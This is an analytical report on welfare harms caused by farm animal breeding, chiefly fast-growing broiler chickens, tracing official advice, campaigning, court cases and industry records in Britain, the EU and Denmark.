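The government does not appear to have published a response to the 2026 opinion, and no law requires one. By contrast, ministers must respond to the Animal Sentience Committee, which was set up under a 2022 Act to examine whether they have taken animals' welfare into account in their decisions. When the committee publishes a report, the minister concerned must lay a response before Parliament within three months (UK Government, 2026). The advisers on farm breeding waited 37 months for an answer to their 2004 report.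 A three-month deadline could not have made the minister agree, but the refusal, and the argument about it, would have come almost three years earlier.

### What happened in Brussels

The EU's advisers reached much the same conclusion. In March 2000 the Commission's Scientific Committee on Animal Health and Animal Welfare published a report on broilers. The committee described the birds' main problems, including leg disorders, heart failure and the severe rationing of parent birds' feed, as side effects of intense selection for growth and efficient use of feed.

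The EU's first law specifically on broilers, Directive 2007/43/EC, followed in June 2007. It limits the weight of chicken a farmer may keep per square metre and sets standards for light, litter and air. It does not limit how fast the birds grow. Instead, Article 6 required the Commission to report by the end of 2010 on how genetics contributed to poor welfare in chickens, and allowed it to propose legislation with the report if necessary.

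The European Food Safety Authority, which gives the EU scientific advice, supplied the opinions the Commission needed in 2010. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee noted that the Authority had called for better reporting and more transparency about welfare data. The Commission published its own report in April 2016, more than five years late, and no legislation on growth followed.

In 2023 the Authority went further, recommending in *Welfare of broilers on farm* that broilers gain no more than 50 g a day. A chick that reaches 2.2 kg in 35 days has gained a little over 60 g a day, so the limit would rule out the standard strains. The advice was far more specific than anything the British committees had proposed, and a regulator could enforce it by weighing birds.

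The Commission promised in 2020 to propose new animal welfare laws by the end of 2023. It then proposed rules on transporting animals and on the trade in cats and dogs. In 2025 it consulted the public about farms, with cages as a main subject. The broiler directive still sets no limit on growth. British ministers had argued in 2007 that breeding was better dealt with at the European level, but Britain left the EU in 2020.

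### How long the same advice has stood

Several recommendations have lasted longer than the committees that first made them. The table shows the number of years from when official advisers first made each one to 2026.

| Recommendation | First made | Made again | Years | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce leg problems in broilers | 1992 | 2004 (asked for proof of improvement) | 34 | Companies select for leg health; outsiders cannot easily check the results |
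| An independent body to assess breeding | 1993 | 1995, 1998 (cloning only), 2002, 2004 | 33 | Refused in 2007; planned in England for gene-edited animals only |
| Several years' monitoring of new techniques or breeds | 1993 | 2004 | 33 | Partly accepted in 2007 |
| Breed parent birds that need not go hungry | 1998 | None | 28 | Farms still ration standard strains |
| Independent analysis of welfare data | 2004 | 2026 | 22 | Poultry, pig and salmon companies control their own data |
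| Feed welfare data from farms back to breeders | 2004 | 2012, 2026 | 22 | Companies collect some; no general system |

An issue can have a long count even when there has been some progress on it. Leg health has the longest count, yet broilers' legs have probably improved more than anything else in the table. Advisers also repeat recommendations that people have only partly met, as with the data from farms.

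Some of the advice became weaker when it was repeated. In 2004 the Council said that an independent body "must" analyse the data. In 2026 the Animal Welfare Committee called objective, independent analysis a prerequisite for ethical breeding, but did not say who should do it. In its formal recommendations on data, the committee left out independent analysis and asked stakeholders to share what they can.

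### What did change

The reports from 2004 onwards agree that breeding goals have broadened. Pig breeders used to select sows for the largest possible litters, and many of the extra piglets died. By 2012 some companies were instead selecting for the number of piglets a sow could rear, which meant counting teats and survivors as well as births. Salmon breeders were selecting for resistance to disease and sea lice, and at least some companies breeding hens and pigs were using or considering measures of feather pecking and tail biting.

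It is hard to tell how much of this the advisers caused. Some breeding companies were selecting for leg health in the 1970s, well before the Council wrote about broilers. The Animal Welfare Committee credits many of the changes since 2012 to pressure from society and the market, helped by better technology. The strongest evidence for the Council's influence is on dairy cows, where the national index moved in the direction the Council had recommended. But the index's rankings of bulls were public, and farmers had their own reasons to want cows that lasted.

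In 2012 the Farm Animal Welfare Committee noted that new breeding goals were harder to introduce where the link between good welfare and profit was less clear. Farmers earn nothing from a piglet that dies, so the new goals for pigs paid for themselves. Ending the hunger of broiler breeders would cost money, and that hunger has changed least of all the harms the Council described in the 1990s.

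## What did campaigners and journalists add?

By 1998 Britain's official advisers had described the hunger of broiler breeders, the parents of meat chickens. Unlike those advisers, campaign groups can sue a minister who ignores them or embarrass a restaurant chain. Campaigners and sympathetic journalists have worked on breeding harms mainly by compiling scattered research, filming inside farms, going to court and pressing the companies that buy chicken. Only filming produces new observations of animals, and film is poor evidence about genetic causes. In their other work, campaigners relied on other people's findings and tried to make them harder to ignore.

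### Compiling the science

In July 1995, Compassion in World Farming's charitable trust published *Modern Breeding Technologies and the Welfare of Farm Animals* (D'Silva and Stevenson, 1995). D'Silva and Stevenson argued that cages and crates had attracted much more public attention than breeding. They described harms in broilers, pigs, turkeys, beef cattle and laying hens, but did no experiments of their own. Their chapter on selective breeding has twelve references: five scientific publications, two official reports, one conference talk and four interviews from "Fast life in the food chain", a 1992 episode of the BBC science series Horizon.

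The most important of these sources was a 1992 study in the Veterinary Record, in which Kestin and colleagues scored how intensively reared broilers walked. They found some abnormality in 90% of the birds. They thought 26% walked badly enough that chronic pain was likely, and 2% could move only by crawling or using their wings. Their results also suggested that genes contributed substantially, so scientists had noticed the harm and linked it to breeding three years before the charity's report.

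D'Silva and Stevenson applied these percentages to the national flock, then about 600 million birds a year, and concluded that some 150 million suffered chronic pain. They assumed that the birds in the study were typical, arguing only that there was "no reason to think" otherwise. University of Bristol researchers later supported this assumption with a survey of 176 British flocks, published in 2008, in which about 28% of birds walked poorly.

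Most of the other claims also had traceable sources, including the 1991 turkey drug trial by Duncan and colleagues, a 1987 paper on pigs by Dämmrich, and the Farm Animal Welfare Council's broiler report.

| Claim in the 1995 report | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Nearly every broiler farm visited had leg problems | Farm Animal Welfare Council, 1992 |
| Diseased hips cause male turkeys chronic pain | Duncan and colleagues, 1991 |
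| Up to 70% of breeding male turkeys have damaged hips | Interview on Horizon, 1992 |
| The heart is 0.38% of body weight in wild boar and 0.21% in a modern Landrace pig | Dämmrich, 1987 |
| Repeated caesareans cause healing problems in Belgian Blues | Interviews on Horizon, 1992 |
| Ascites, a result of heart failure, kills 1% of broilers | Agricultural and Food Research Council, no reference given |
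| About 70% of laying hens develop osteoporosis | No source given |

The report was generally faithful to its sources, but it sometimes drew stronger conclusions than they supported. The turkey trial showed that bad hips hurt, but it didn't compare strains. The osteoporosis figure came from hens that also spent their lives in cages, and the report listed lack of movement as one of the causes. A pig's heart can become a smaller share of its body because the pig carries more meat, so the comparison with wild boar doesn't by itself show that the heart is too weak.

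In the foreword, the theologian Andrew Linzey accused scientists of lending their skills to commerce, and accused government welfare committees of going along with it. Much of the evidence that follows comes from scientists and one of those committees.

The charity added a single account of the problem across species, written for people who did not read the Veterinary Record, and attached demands to it. It wanted the law to recognise animals as sentient, forbid breeding techniques that cause pain, and reverse the selection that had already done harm. Three years later, the EU adopted the directive that Britain copied into Paragraph 29, the rule against keeping animals whose genes can be expected to harm them. The report was probably not the source of this rule, because the Council of Europe had agreed almost the same wording in 1992.

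The report gave more pages to artificial insemination, embryo transfer and cloning than to ordinary selection. The newest techniques were also the main concern of official inquiries at the time. The report recorded one warning from the veterinary profession. In 1992 Francis Anthony, a former president of the British Veterinary Association, said that vets were performing more caesareans as farmers implanted large beef embryos in dairy cows.

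### Filming inside a Danish chicken house

In October 2026 the Danish broadcaster TV 2 showed hidden-camera footage from a chicken house in northern Jutland. The birds were getting three hours of darkness a day instead of the required six, according to B.T.'s *TV 2-optagelser viser ulovligheder på dansk kyllingefarm* (2026). Chickens do not eat in the dark, so they had 21 hours a day to feed instead of 18. Peter Sandøe, the Copenhagen bioethicist who co-wrote the history of Denmark's Belgian Blues, told TV 2 that the extra light made the birds eat more and rest less, which increased the physical strain on them.

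The illegal lighting was a husbandry breach that the farmer could have corrected by resetting a timer. The birds were Ross 308s, some of which grow so heavy that they struggle to walk. But viewers could not tell from the film how much of any lameness came from the strain, because the lighting would have made birds of any strain eat more.

On 28 October Christian Rabjerg Madsen, the minister for nature and animal welfare, nevertheless said he wanted to work for a national ban on producing fast-growing chickens, known in Denmark as "turbo chickens". He added that the government would first have to examine the legal and economic questions, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Minister vil arbejde for forbud mod turbokyllinger i Danmark* (2026). Bryant's *Denmark pushes for an EU ban on ‘turbo chickens’* (2026) reports that he also wanted the EU to ban the birds.

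It is unclear how much of this the film caused. Frølich (2026), in *Minister bakker op*, reports that the minister and several parties called for a ban in the wake of the programme. But B.T.'s *Bred skare af partier vil forbyde turbokyllinger* (2026), published the evening before the minister spoke, explains the parties' change of mind without mentioning the footage. Pigs' living conditions had been a major issue in the general election that March. Ellen Emilie Mindegaard-Müllertz, animal welfare spokesperson for the Moderates, said that parties which had acted on pigs now had to do the same for chickens.

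Her party had voted the other way in 2024, when the Danish parliament rejected a proposal to ban the production, sale and import of the Ross 308. The proposal failed partly because the government of the day, which included the Moderates, preferred an EU solution. By early November 2026 nine parties had pledged to work towards a ban, according to Restaurant Online's *Denmark is moving to ban frankenchickens. UK food businesses should take note* (2026). Its author, Connor Jackson, who runs the animal rights group Anima, says his Danish and Norwegian colleagues had been campaigning on the subject for a decade. The film probably affected the timing of the minister's announcement more than the parties' willingness to support it.

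Jeppe Mouritsen, who chairs the poultry section of the Danish Agriculture and Food Council, denied that the footage was typical of Danish farms. The food authority's figures gave him limited support. About a third of its visits to chicken producers that year had ended in a sanction, and it had reported five producers to the police. If inspectors concentrate on farms they already suspect, the rate among all farms would be lower.

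Mouritsen also raised the issue of imports, saying that politicians could not demand one standard in the chicken house and accept another in the supermarket chiller (Andersen, 2026, *L&F Fjerkræ*). Sandøe, who had called the lighting on the farm unacceptable, also had doubts about a ban, warning that it would undoubtedly move production out of Denmark and leave cheap chicken on the shelves (Gammelgaard, 2026, *Ekspert advarer*). About 75.5 million of the nearly 118 million broilers that Denmark produced in 2025 were fast-growing. If imports replaced them all, just as many birds would suffer, but where Danish inspectors could not go.

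That is the worst case, and supermarkets could prevent much of it. According to Anima, fast-growing birds make up two thirds of the chickens sold by the Salling group's chains but only 15% at Rema 1000. Importers cannot sell fast-growing chicken through Rema if Rema refuses to buy it. Mouritsen also wanted retailers to share responsibility, so producers and campaigners were asking for much the same thing.

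The 2024 proposal would have dealt with imports by law, but a national import ban could conflict with the EU rules on free movement of goods that stopped Sweden from banning Belgian Blues. At the end of November 2026, the new plan was still a proposal. *Bagdøren står pivåben* (Attrup, 2026) reports that Denmark would be unable to keep out the same kind of chicken from Brazil, China or Thailand.

The wording of any ban will also matter. Much of the Danish debate has been about one strain, the Ross 308, but farmers could respond to a ban on that strain alone by buying a similar bird from another company. A limit on growth, such as the one the European Food Safety Authority recommends, would be harder to avoid because it would apply to every strain.

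Swedish campaigners had released similar footage two months earlier. Project 1882's *New footage from inside the Swedish chicken industry* (2026) describes bloody, injured and dead birds on several farms, all of which the group reported to the police. Its chief executive, Benny Andersson, blamed the breed and said that these were not isolated incidents. Finding the same injuries on many farms makes it less likely that one careless farmer was responsible, but it doesn't show how much the breed contributed, because hardly any Swedish farms keep another strain for comparison. The Ross 308 accounts for about 99% of Swedish production, according to *Kycklingras hotas av förbud*, an article in the Swedish farming paper ATL.

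That figure also helps explain why a ban is easier to consider in Denmark. Danish companies had been investing in slower-growing breeds for several years, so more than a third of the country's production already complied. Sweden would have to replace almost all its birds.

### Going to court

In 2003, Compassion in World Farming sued the British government over the hunger of broiler breeders. It argued that Defra, the farming ministry, was wrong to tolerate farmers rationing the birds' feed. English regulations required farmers to give animals enough food to keep them healthy, meet their nutritional needs and promote "a positive state of well-being". The High Court rejected the claim, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the charity's appeal in 2004.

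Scientists had good evidence that the birds were hungry, but hunger was an awkward basis for a lawsuit because a ban on rationing would have replaced one harm with another. Only a different strain would avoid both harms, and a rule about feeding does not determine which strain a farmer may keep.

The Humane League UK, another campaign group, later challenged the choice of strain directly. It asked the High Court to declare that Defra had misread Paragraph 29, both in its code of practice for meat chickens and in its system for monitoring their welfare. The code advises farmers to consider health and welfare "in addition to productivity" when they choose a strain. The court dismissed the claim in 2023, and three appeal judges unanimously dismissed the appeal in December 2024. Other organisations supported each side, with the National Farmers' Union taking part as an interested party and the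 RSPCA and the British Poultry Council as interveners, according to the Court of Appeal's *Humane League UK -v- Secretary of State* (2024).

The Humane League lost its case against the government, but the judges rejected or narrowed several of the government's arguments, according to the group's own account in *What does the result of our court case against the Government actually mean?* (Gifford, 2025). The government had argued, for example, that farmers did not need to know the science before choosing a strain of chicken. The judges held that a reasonable keeper would at least know that fast-growing chickens were controversial and would take some steps to find out more.

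The government also argued that a ban on "any detrimental effect" would outlaw every chicken, since slow-growing birds can go lame too. The judges replied that a harm need not be obvious or severe to count, but that minor or brief effects fall outside the rule. Lord Justice Underhill added that the rule should not apply if only an insignificant proportion of a breed suffers, but he did not say what proportion that would be.

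According to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2024), there is "no question of balancing" higher productivity against harm that comes from an animal's genes. If a breed can reasonably be expected to suffer such harm, nobody may farm it, however profitable it is. This rule is stricter than the breeding industry's own code, which allows a compromise between productivity and harm.

But the judges refused to decide whether fast-growing chickens are such a breed. The government disputed the trials, and judicial review, which examines how officials act, is badly suited to settling scientific disagreements. By the end of the hearing, the Humane League had accepted this and stopped asking for a ruling that the policy was unlawful. Lord Justice Males came closest to a view, though he stressed that it depended on the RSPCA's conclusions about heart and leg problems being correct. If they were,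 he thought it likely that no improvement in conditions could prevent the harm, and that Paragraph 29 would therefore prohibit the breed.

Both sides described the result as a success. Gifford admitted that the group had lost but called the ruling a "legal breakthrough". In the British Poultry Council's *Conventional poultry production crucial to UK food security* (2024), the trade body's chief executive said the ruling "reinforces trust in the expertise of our sector". The judgment supports Gifford's claim more. The judges interpreted the law largely as his group wanted and expressed no opinion on the industry's expertise.

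A prosecutor would still have to prove that better conditions cannot cure the harm. In the invented table used earlier to separate breed from housing, the 12-point gap in lameness that remained between the strains would count against the fast strain on the court's reading, but the 8 points that better housing removed would not.

The Scottish trial comes fairly close to that comparison. Its birds had dry litter and more space than usual, but the fast-growing breeds were still much lamer than the slower ones. Growers could perhaps protect the birds' legs by rationing their feed, but the broilers might then go hungry, as their parents do.

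No one had brought a prosecution under Paragraph 29 by February 2025, although both Defra and local councils had the power to do so. The Humane League's lawyers have since tried to get councils to act. In *Bred to suffer*, Bowles (2026) says they had sent formal complaints to five local authorities by December 2026, based on investigations at commercial farms. Bowles, a solicitor at the firm that submitted the complaints, writes that some of the birds had problems even where the investigators had no significant concerns about their surroundings.

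The complaints include hock burns, foot sores and dirty feathers, which have a lot to do with wet litter. They also include suspected bone disorders and signs of ascites, which are better evidence about growth, but somebody would have to examine the birds to confirm a diagnosis made from film.

The complainants therefore ask the councils to obtain breed and delivery records, growth curves, mortality and culling figures, veterinary records and post-mortem findings. These are much of what a court would need, and campaigners cannot get them by filming. If a council collected them, the case might produce useful evidence even without a conviction. But the keeper, not the breeding company, would still face prosecution.

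### Pressing the buyers

Campaigners have had their largest effects on what companies buy. According to Jackson, Anima and its allies popularised the word "turbokylling", or turbo chicken, in Denmark and Norway, and it has since entered both countries' dictionaries. They negotiated with retailers, restaurants and producers, and then ran public campaigns against companies that lagged behind or broke their promises.

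Jackson says the results include the Norwegian industry's decision to abandon fast-growing breeds by the end of 2027. Dutch retailers have already stopped selling them, and every German supermarket has promised to do so by 2030. He has an obvious interest in crediting campaigners, and richer shoppers or competition between supermarkets may have contributed. But companies had little reason to switch to a more expensive bird until somebody made it embarrassing to sell the cheaper one.

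Campaigners in Britain relied mainly on the Better Chicken Commitment, a pledge they asked food companies to sign. UK signatories promised to meet its terms by 2026. The terms include a limit of 30 kg of birds per square metre, natural light, perches, more humane slaughter and audits by an outside body. They also include a list of acceptable strains, such as the Hubbard JA757, the slow-growing bird in the Scottish trial. A breeding company can get another strain accepted if the strain passes the RSPCA's welfare assessment protocol.

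Under the breed rule, a strain had to pass a test that the breeding company did not design, which was the kind of outside assessment that ministers had refused to set up in 2007. It was weaker than a public regulator would have been, because the RSPCA also campaigns for slower-growing birds and a company that disliked the test could ignore it unless its customers cared.

British buyers accepted the rule on space more readily than the rule on breed. Their commitments helped reduce stocking densities nationally, but around nine in ten chickens eaten in Britain are still fast-growing, according to Jackson. Waitrose completed its move to slower-growing breeds in 2025, and M&S has made the same change for its fresh chicken.

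Most restaurant chains did not follow. Eighteen brands, including KFC and Nando's, left the pledge in February 2026, the year of its deadline. Knoetze, the poultry vet who backed their new forum, had warned against neglecting management. The British Poultry Council had earlier defended conventional chicken as affordable and "low-impact", and said no alternative could match its productivity.

The industry's best argument is about resources. In the Scottish trial, the slow breed needed 21–30% more feed per kilogram of growth than the fast breeds. In a 2024 study for AVEC, the European poultry producers' association, the consultants ADAS estimated that meeting the whole commitment would raise production costs by 37.5% per kilogram of meat and greenhouse gas emissions by 24.4%. The producers paid for those figures, but a bird that eats more and lives longer would very probably cost more to raise.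 People who care about both chickens and the climate therefore face a conflict, unless they eat less chicken.

Campaigners reply that the companies knew most of this when they signed. They also cite an RSPCA survey in which 87% of respondents wanted UK supermarkets to stop selling fast-growing chickens, though it is easier to say this in a survey than to pay more for chicken. Waitrose and the Dutch supermarkets show that some large buyers can make the change, but not that a fast-food chain could do so at the same price.

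The withdrawal also exposed a weakness in voluntary pledges. Farmers are reluctant to invest in slower-growing birds until buyers commit to taking them, and buyers can then cite the shortage as a reason not to commit. By leaving together, the 18 chains also spread the blame, since campaigners can more easily single out a chain that breaks its word alone.

### Why pedigree dogs changed sooner

British dog breeding shows that a film can bring about change when somebody has the power to respond to it. In August 2008 the BBC broadcast Pedigree Dogs Exposed, a documentary by Jemima Harrison about inherited disease in show dogs. It showed Cavalier King Charles spaniels with syringomyelia, a painful condition linked to a skull too small for the brain. Vets and geneticists already knew about many of the diseases. The film publicised them, much as Compassion in World Farming's report had tried to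 do for problems in farm animals, but it reached a far larger audience.

The RSPCA withdrew its support from Crufts, the country's main dog show, and the BBC stopped televising it. Three inquiries followed. The RSPCA commissioned one and a parliamentary group held another, and both reported in 2009. The Kennel Club and the charity Dogs Trust funded the third, and its leader, the zoologist Patrick Bateson, reported in January 2010. He recommended an independent advisory council on dog breeding, which began work later that year, but livestock breeding still has no similar body.

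The Kennel Club registers pedigree dogs, so it could change the rules for all of them at once. It revised its breed standards, and from March 2009 it refused to register puppies from matings between parents and offspring or between siblings. In 2012 it introduced veterinary checks for the best-of-breed winners in 15 high-risk breeds. Six of the 15 winners failed these checks at that year's Crufts.

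Chicken breeding has no equivalent of the Kennel Club, and each company keeps its own pedigrees. The Kennel Club had let researchers at Imperial College London analyse its records, and their study of inbreeding came out in the same year as the film. Dog owners also live with their animals and pay the vet bills, so they have their own reasons to want healthier dogs.

Even so, the reforms had limits. Later analysis of the Kennel Club's records found that inbreeding had begun to slow around 2000, well before the film. Although the club could control which puppies it registered, it could not control which breeds people wanted. Registrations of French bulldogs, whose flat faces often make it hard for them to breathe, rose from a few hundred in 2008 to more than 36,000 in 2018.

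## Did outsiders find the harms first, and how often were they right?

Vets and geneticists knew about many of the diseases of pedigree dogs before the BBC filmed them. Breeding companies may also have known about harms in farm animals long before a scientist or campaigner described them. A company can record a defect for decades without telling anyone, so we have to distinguish who first knew of a harm from who first published it.

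The table covers eight breeding harms. Each date is the earliest that a source gives, so earlier ones may exist, and "not found" does not mean nobody knew. Most of the inside dates for chickens come from accounts that companies published much later.

| Harm | First outside report | Earliest known inside record | Who bore the cost | Official recognition | First change in breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
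| Lameness in broilers | 1984, using a company's birds; 1992, using commercially reared birds | 1960s | Mainly the bird; the grower for culls | 1992 | 1960s–70s |
| Hunger in broiler breeders | 1993 | Not found | The bird; the farm saves on feed | 1998 | Not found for standard strains |
| Lameness and infertility in dairy cows | 1997 | 1970s (Nordic countries) | Cow and farmer | 1997 | 1970s (Nordic countries); by 2004 (UK) |
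| Difficult births in Belgian Blues | 1989 | Before the 1950s | The cow; the farmer, who recovered it in the price | 1989 | 1998 (Denmark) |
| Bone fractures in hens | 1989 (Gregory and Wilkins) | Not found | Mainly the hen | 2012 | Not found |
| Pig stress syndrome | Not found | Not found | Pig and farmer | Not found | Not found |
| Ascites in broilers | By 1995 | Probably 1980s | Bird and grower | 2000 (EU) | Probably 1980s |
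| Large litters and piglet deaths | Not found | Not found | Piglets and sow; partly the farmer | By 2012 | By 2012 |

The earliest dated record comes from insiders in four cases: lameness in broilers, dairy disease, Belgian Blue births and ascites, in which fluid collects in the belly of a chicken whose heart is failing. For the hunger of broiler breeders and broken bones in hens, the only dated records come from outsiders. There are too few dated records of the two pig harms to tell which group was first.

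Outsiders were also slow. The commercial broiler emerged mainly after the Second World War, so they took roughly 45 years to detect lameness and 50 to detect the parent birds' hunger. For Belgian Blues, the lag was 30 to 40 years, counting from the high prices of the 1950s. Official advisers accepted the two broiler harms within five years of the main outside studies. Most of the delay came before those studies, when nobody outside the industry was measuring how broilers walked or how hungry their parents were.

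### What the breeders knew

*Decades of Breeding for Welfare and Sustainability* (Duggan, Ralph and colleagues, 2023), written by Aviagen staff, dates the company's selection against leg defects to the 1960s, selection for leg strength to the 1970s and X-ray screening of live birds to 1989. A company has a reason to date its welfare work early, but there is some corroboration. One member of the team that scored the birds' legs worked on it from 1965 to 2012. *Welfare assessment of turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo gallopavo) on farm* reports that turkey breeders also included leg health in their programmes in the 1970s, well before the 1991 drug trial suggested that bad hips were painful.

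Later, in 1984, Mercer and Hill published the first estimates of how strongly genes influence bowed legs, splayed legs and crooked toes, using three of the company's pure lines. Aviagen then selected harder for sound legs and began the records that Kapell, Hill and colleagues published in 2012 in *Twenty-five years of selection for improved leg health in purebred broiler lines*. They acknowledged that breeders had published little about long-term improvements in leg health. Outsiders had waited 27 years for the full series, although a shorter industry paper had reported some of the trends in 2000.

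The results reflect well on the breeders. The records cover about 4.8 million birds from three lines used to produce the Ross 308 and Ross 708. Trained staff examined the birds at five or six weeks old and did not breed from any with bent leg bones or crooked toes. Each year, the proportion with bent leg bones fell by 0.6–0.9 percentage points, while the birds became 34–39 g heavier.

The same paper shows what would probably have happened without this effort. Its estimates for one line can go into the earlier formula for a correlated response, with weight under selection, bent legs changing along with it, and the selection intensity again 1.5:

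1.5 × 0.63 × 0.19 × 0.20 × 30.2 = 1.08 percentage points a generation.

The genetic correlation is only 0.20, yet selecting for weight alone would have given bent legs to about one more bird in every hundred each generation. Mercer and Hill had predicted that selection for weight would at best hold leg defects steady. The 2012 paper, co-written by Hill, a University of Edinburgh geneticist, showed that this prediction was too pessimistic.

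The trend is less certain than the number of birds suggests. Kapell and colleagues did not correct it for changes in feed, lighting and litter. The figures for crooked toes are also hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Prevalence fell by 1.2–2.3 percentage points a year between 1986 and 1996, so at least 12–23% of birds must have had crooked toes at the start, but Mercer and Hill had found only 3–5% in the same lines in 1984. Stricter scoring may explain the jump. If so, other changes in scoring could account for some of the later fall.

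Whether birds on farms benefited matters more, and Canadian figures suggest that they did, at least for the worst deformities. Slaughterhouses there condemned 4.8 chickens in every 10,000 for bent legs in 1999 and 0.2 in 2007. But *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008), the Bristol survey of British flocks, found poor walking about as common as in Kestin's 1992 study. A 1992 comparison is missing for the worst cases, but 3.3% of the birds in the 2008 survey could hardly walk, even though farms culled lame ones. The two studies sampled birds differently, but together they give no sign that broilers' walking had improved.

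Both sides can be right, because the breeders were looking for deformities while the university scientists were watching birds walk, and a bird with straight legs can still be lame. Aviagen added a gait score to its broiler breeding goal in 2011, 19 years after Kestin's study.

More recent company figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Duggan and colleagues report that the share of Ross 308s with an "acceptable" gait on a company trial farm rose from 70% in 2016 to 90% in 2022. They define acceptable as a score of 0 to 3, although a 3 generally counts as a sign of pain. By that definition, 30% of the birds scored 4 or 5 in 2016, far more than farm surveys had found. The definition may be a misprint for 0 to 2, but an outside reader cannot check. *Managing health issues in broilers* (2026) says that selection has reduced leg problems, but concludes that fast-growing broilers still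 have gait scores that indicate trouble walking.

Companies could also compare modern birds with older lines, which most outsiders could not do. *Evolutions in Commercial Meat Poultry Breeding* reports that breeders keep control lines they have not developed since the 1970s or 1990s. In 2007 Fleming, Fisher and McAdam compared three modern lines with unselected birds of 1972. The modern birds were much heavier, but they died no more often and generally had better legs. This is evidence against the claim that broilers' legs have kept deteriorating since the 1970s, though the comparison can't show what damage was done before 1972. The two reports are only one page each in a conference's proceedings, which is very short for such an important result.

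Critics helped bring out some of the later evidence. In *Limb Health in Broiler Breeding* (2019), Siegel, Barger and Siewerdt say they published 11 to 14 years of trends from three lines because critics had raised concerns about broilers' skeletons. Two of the three authors worked for Cobb-Vantress. Four of the five defects became less common, but femoral head necrosis, in which the top of the thigh bone breaks down, did not. Staff have to kill a bird to diagnose it, so they can select breeding birds only on their siblings' results. The paper gives each defect's incidence in genetic standard deviations, which show the direction of change but not how many birds had bad legs.

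The Nordic dairy herds are a stronger counterexample to the claim that outsiders found the harms first, because their recording schemes did not depend on a critic's complaint. Nordic farmers, vets and breeding organisations were recording disease and selecting against it at least a decade before the Farm Animal Welfare Council published its 1997 dairy report.

### Does cost decide who finds a harm?

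A possible explanation for much of this is that people in the business find the harms that cost them money, while outsiders find those that hurt only the animals.

The hunger of broiler breeders fits best, since rationing saves the farm money and outside scientists measured its effects on the birds. Ascites also fits, since a broiler that dies of heart failure at five weeks has eaten most of its feed and earns nothing. Aviagen began using an oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, to select for heart and lung function, apparently in the 1980s. Nordic dairy farming also fits well, since the farmers who paid for sick cows belonged to a cooperative system that could do something about them.

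British dairy farming fits the pattern less well. Infertile cows cost farmers money, and longer gaps between calvings show up in any herd's records. Yet the average gap rose to almost 425 days in the mid-2000s, several years after the Council's warning, according to the Animal Welfare Committee. Rising milk yields may have made the loss easier to bear.

Farmers and vets already knew that Belgian Blue cows could not calve without a caesarean, but the carcass was worth more than the operation cost. Outsiders contributed the judgement that this was unacceptable, so they found the harm first only if finding it includes making that judgement.

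Piglet deaths show the same arithmetic, even though there are no dates to show who noticed them first. The Committee's figures for British herds allow a rough calculation:

| | Average indoor herd | Average outdoor herd |
|---|---|---|
| Piglets born per litter | 16.1 | 13.5 |
| Litters per sow per year | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Piglets born per sow per year | 35.4 | 29.7 |
| Piglets weaned per sow per year | 28.3 | 24.7 |
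| Piglets lost per sow per year | about 7 | about 5 |

The indoor sow loses two more piglets a year, including stillbirths, but her owner still has between three and four more to sell. A farmer who compared only the numbers weaned would therefore prefer the larger litters. Housing and breed also differ between these herds, so litter size may not explain all the extra deaths. The usual figure for deaths before weaning leaves out stillbirths, and by that measure the two systems look almost identical, at 12.5% and 12.4%.

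Lameness in broilers fits the hypothesis that breeders find the harms that cost producers money and outsiders find those that cost them little. Breeders found the deformities, which can make a bird worthless, while outsiders documented poor gait in birds that still reached slaughter weight, which costs producers almost nothing. Fractures in hens probably fit too, though some studies have linked them to lower egg production, so they may also cost producers money. Pig stress syndrome should be a good test, because the gene can kill pigs under stress and spoil their meat, but it cannot support the hypothesis without dates showing who found it first.

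The hypothesis therefore needs amending. Businesses notice a harm that costs them money, but breeders have a commercial reason to correct it only when it costs more than the trait that causes it earns. Outsiders are most needed where the harm costs the firm nothing, as with hunger, or where the firm has weighed the cost and accepted it, as with caesareans.

### Where outsiders were wrong

Broken bones in hens are the clearest case of a real harm with a doubtful explanation. Surveys of cage-free flocks have found fractures of the keel, the large breastbone, in up to 97% of hens. Many researchers blamed collisions with perches and other fittings, but the study *Pathological characterization of keel bone fractures in laying hens* did not support an outside blow as the underlying cause.

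The other popular explanation was that breeders had selected hens to lay too many eggs. Dunn, De Koning and colleagues (2021), in *No evidence that selection for egg production persistency causes loss of bone*, admitted that they had often said so themselves. They tested the idea in White Leghorns and Rhode Island Reds by estimating the genetic correlation between egg production and bone quality. They found no evidence of a genetic link between bone quality and egg production after the peak of lay in either breed. In the Leghorns, however, hens with genes for starting to lay early also tended to have genes for weaker bones, with correlations of −0.4 to −0.7.

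A plausible reason is that hens start laying at about 18 weeks, while the keel does not fully harden until 32 to 40 weeks. Duenk, Bovenhuis and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic analysis of keel bone fractures in laying hens*, suggest that calcium demand at the start of lay may delay this hardening. They also point out that new fractures level off or decline after about 49 weeks, when hens are still laying at over 90% of their peak rate, a pattern that egg numbers alone cannot explain.

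Breeding may still be partly responsible for the fractures. Dunn and colleagues measured mainly leg and wing bones, and their measure of keel density had a heritability close to zero, so their results are weak evidence about the keel, the bone that breaks most often. *The Role of Egg Production in the Etiology of Keel Bone Damage* found a strong association between laying and keel fractures, and suggested that selection for high output may contribute. If breeding has made hens start laying earlier, it is still partly to blame, but the remedy would be hens that start later, which might not mean fewer eggs. The Farm Animal Welfare Committee asked in 2012 whether 300 eggs had pushed hens too far, but the age at which hens start laying may matter more than the number of eggs.

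In 1868, long before modern selection, Darwin found chickens' keels so often deformed that he could hardly compare the breeds. This complicates the history further, but it is limited evidence of early keel fractures, because a bent keel is not necessarily broken and early studies often failed to distinguish the two.

Campaigners have also simplified the causes of lameness. *Leg and Heart Problems in Broiler Chickens*, a campaigning text, says selection for fast growth is generally accepted as the main cause. *Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* warns against blaming growth alone, because selection also enlarged the breast and changed the body's proportions. A slower-growing replacement bird might therefore still walk badly if its breast were just as heavy.

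Some outsiders who warned of harms were too pessimistic about what breeding could repair. In 2004 the Council thought the health problems already seen in dairy cows might be difficult to reverse. The average time between calvings has since fallen from almost 425 days to just over 390, which the Animal Welfare Committee credits partly to selection for fertility. Mercer and Hill were also too pessimistic about reducing leg defects through breeding. Both warnings may have contributed to the later improvements, since breeders selected harder against leg defects after 1984 and the dairy index changed after 1997.

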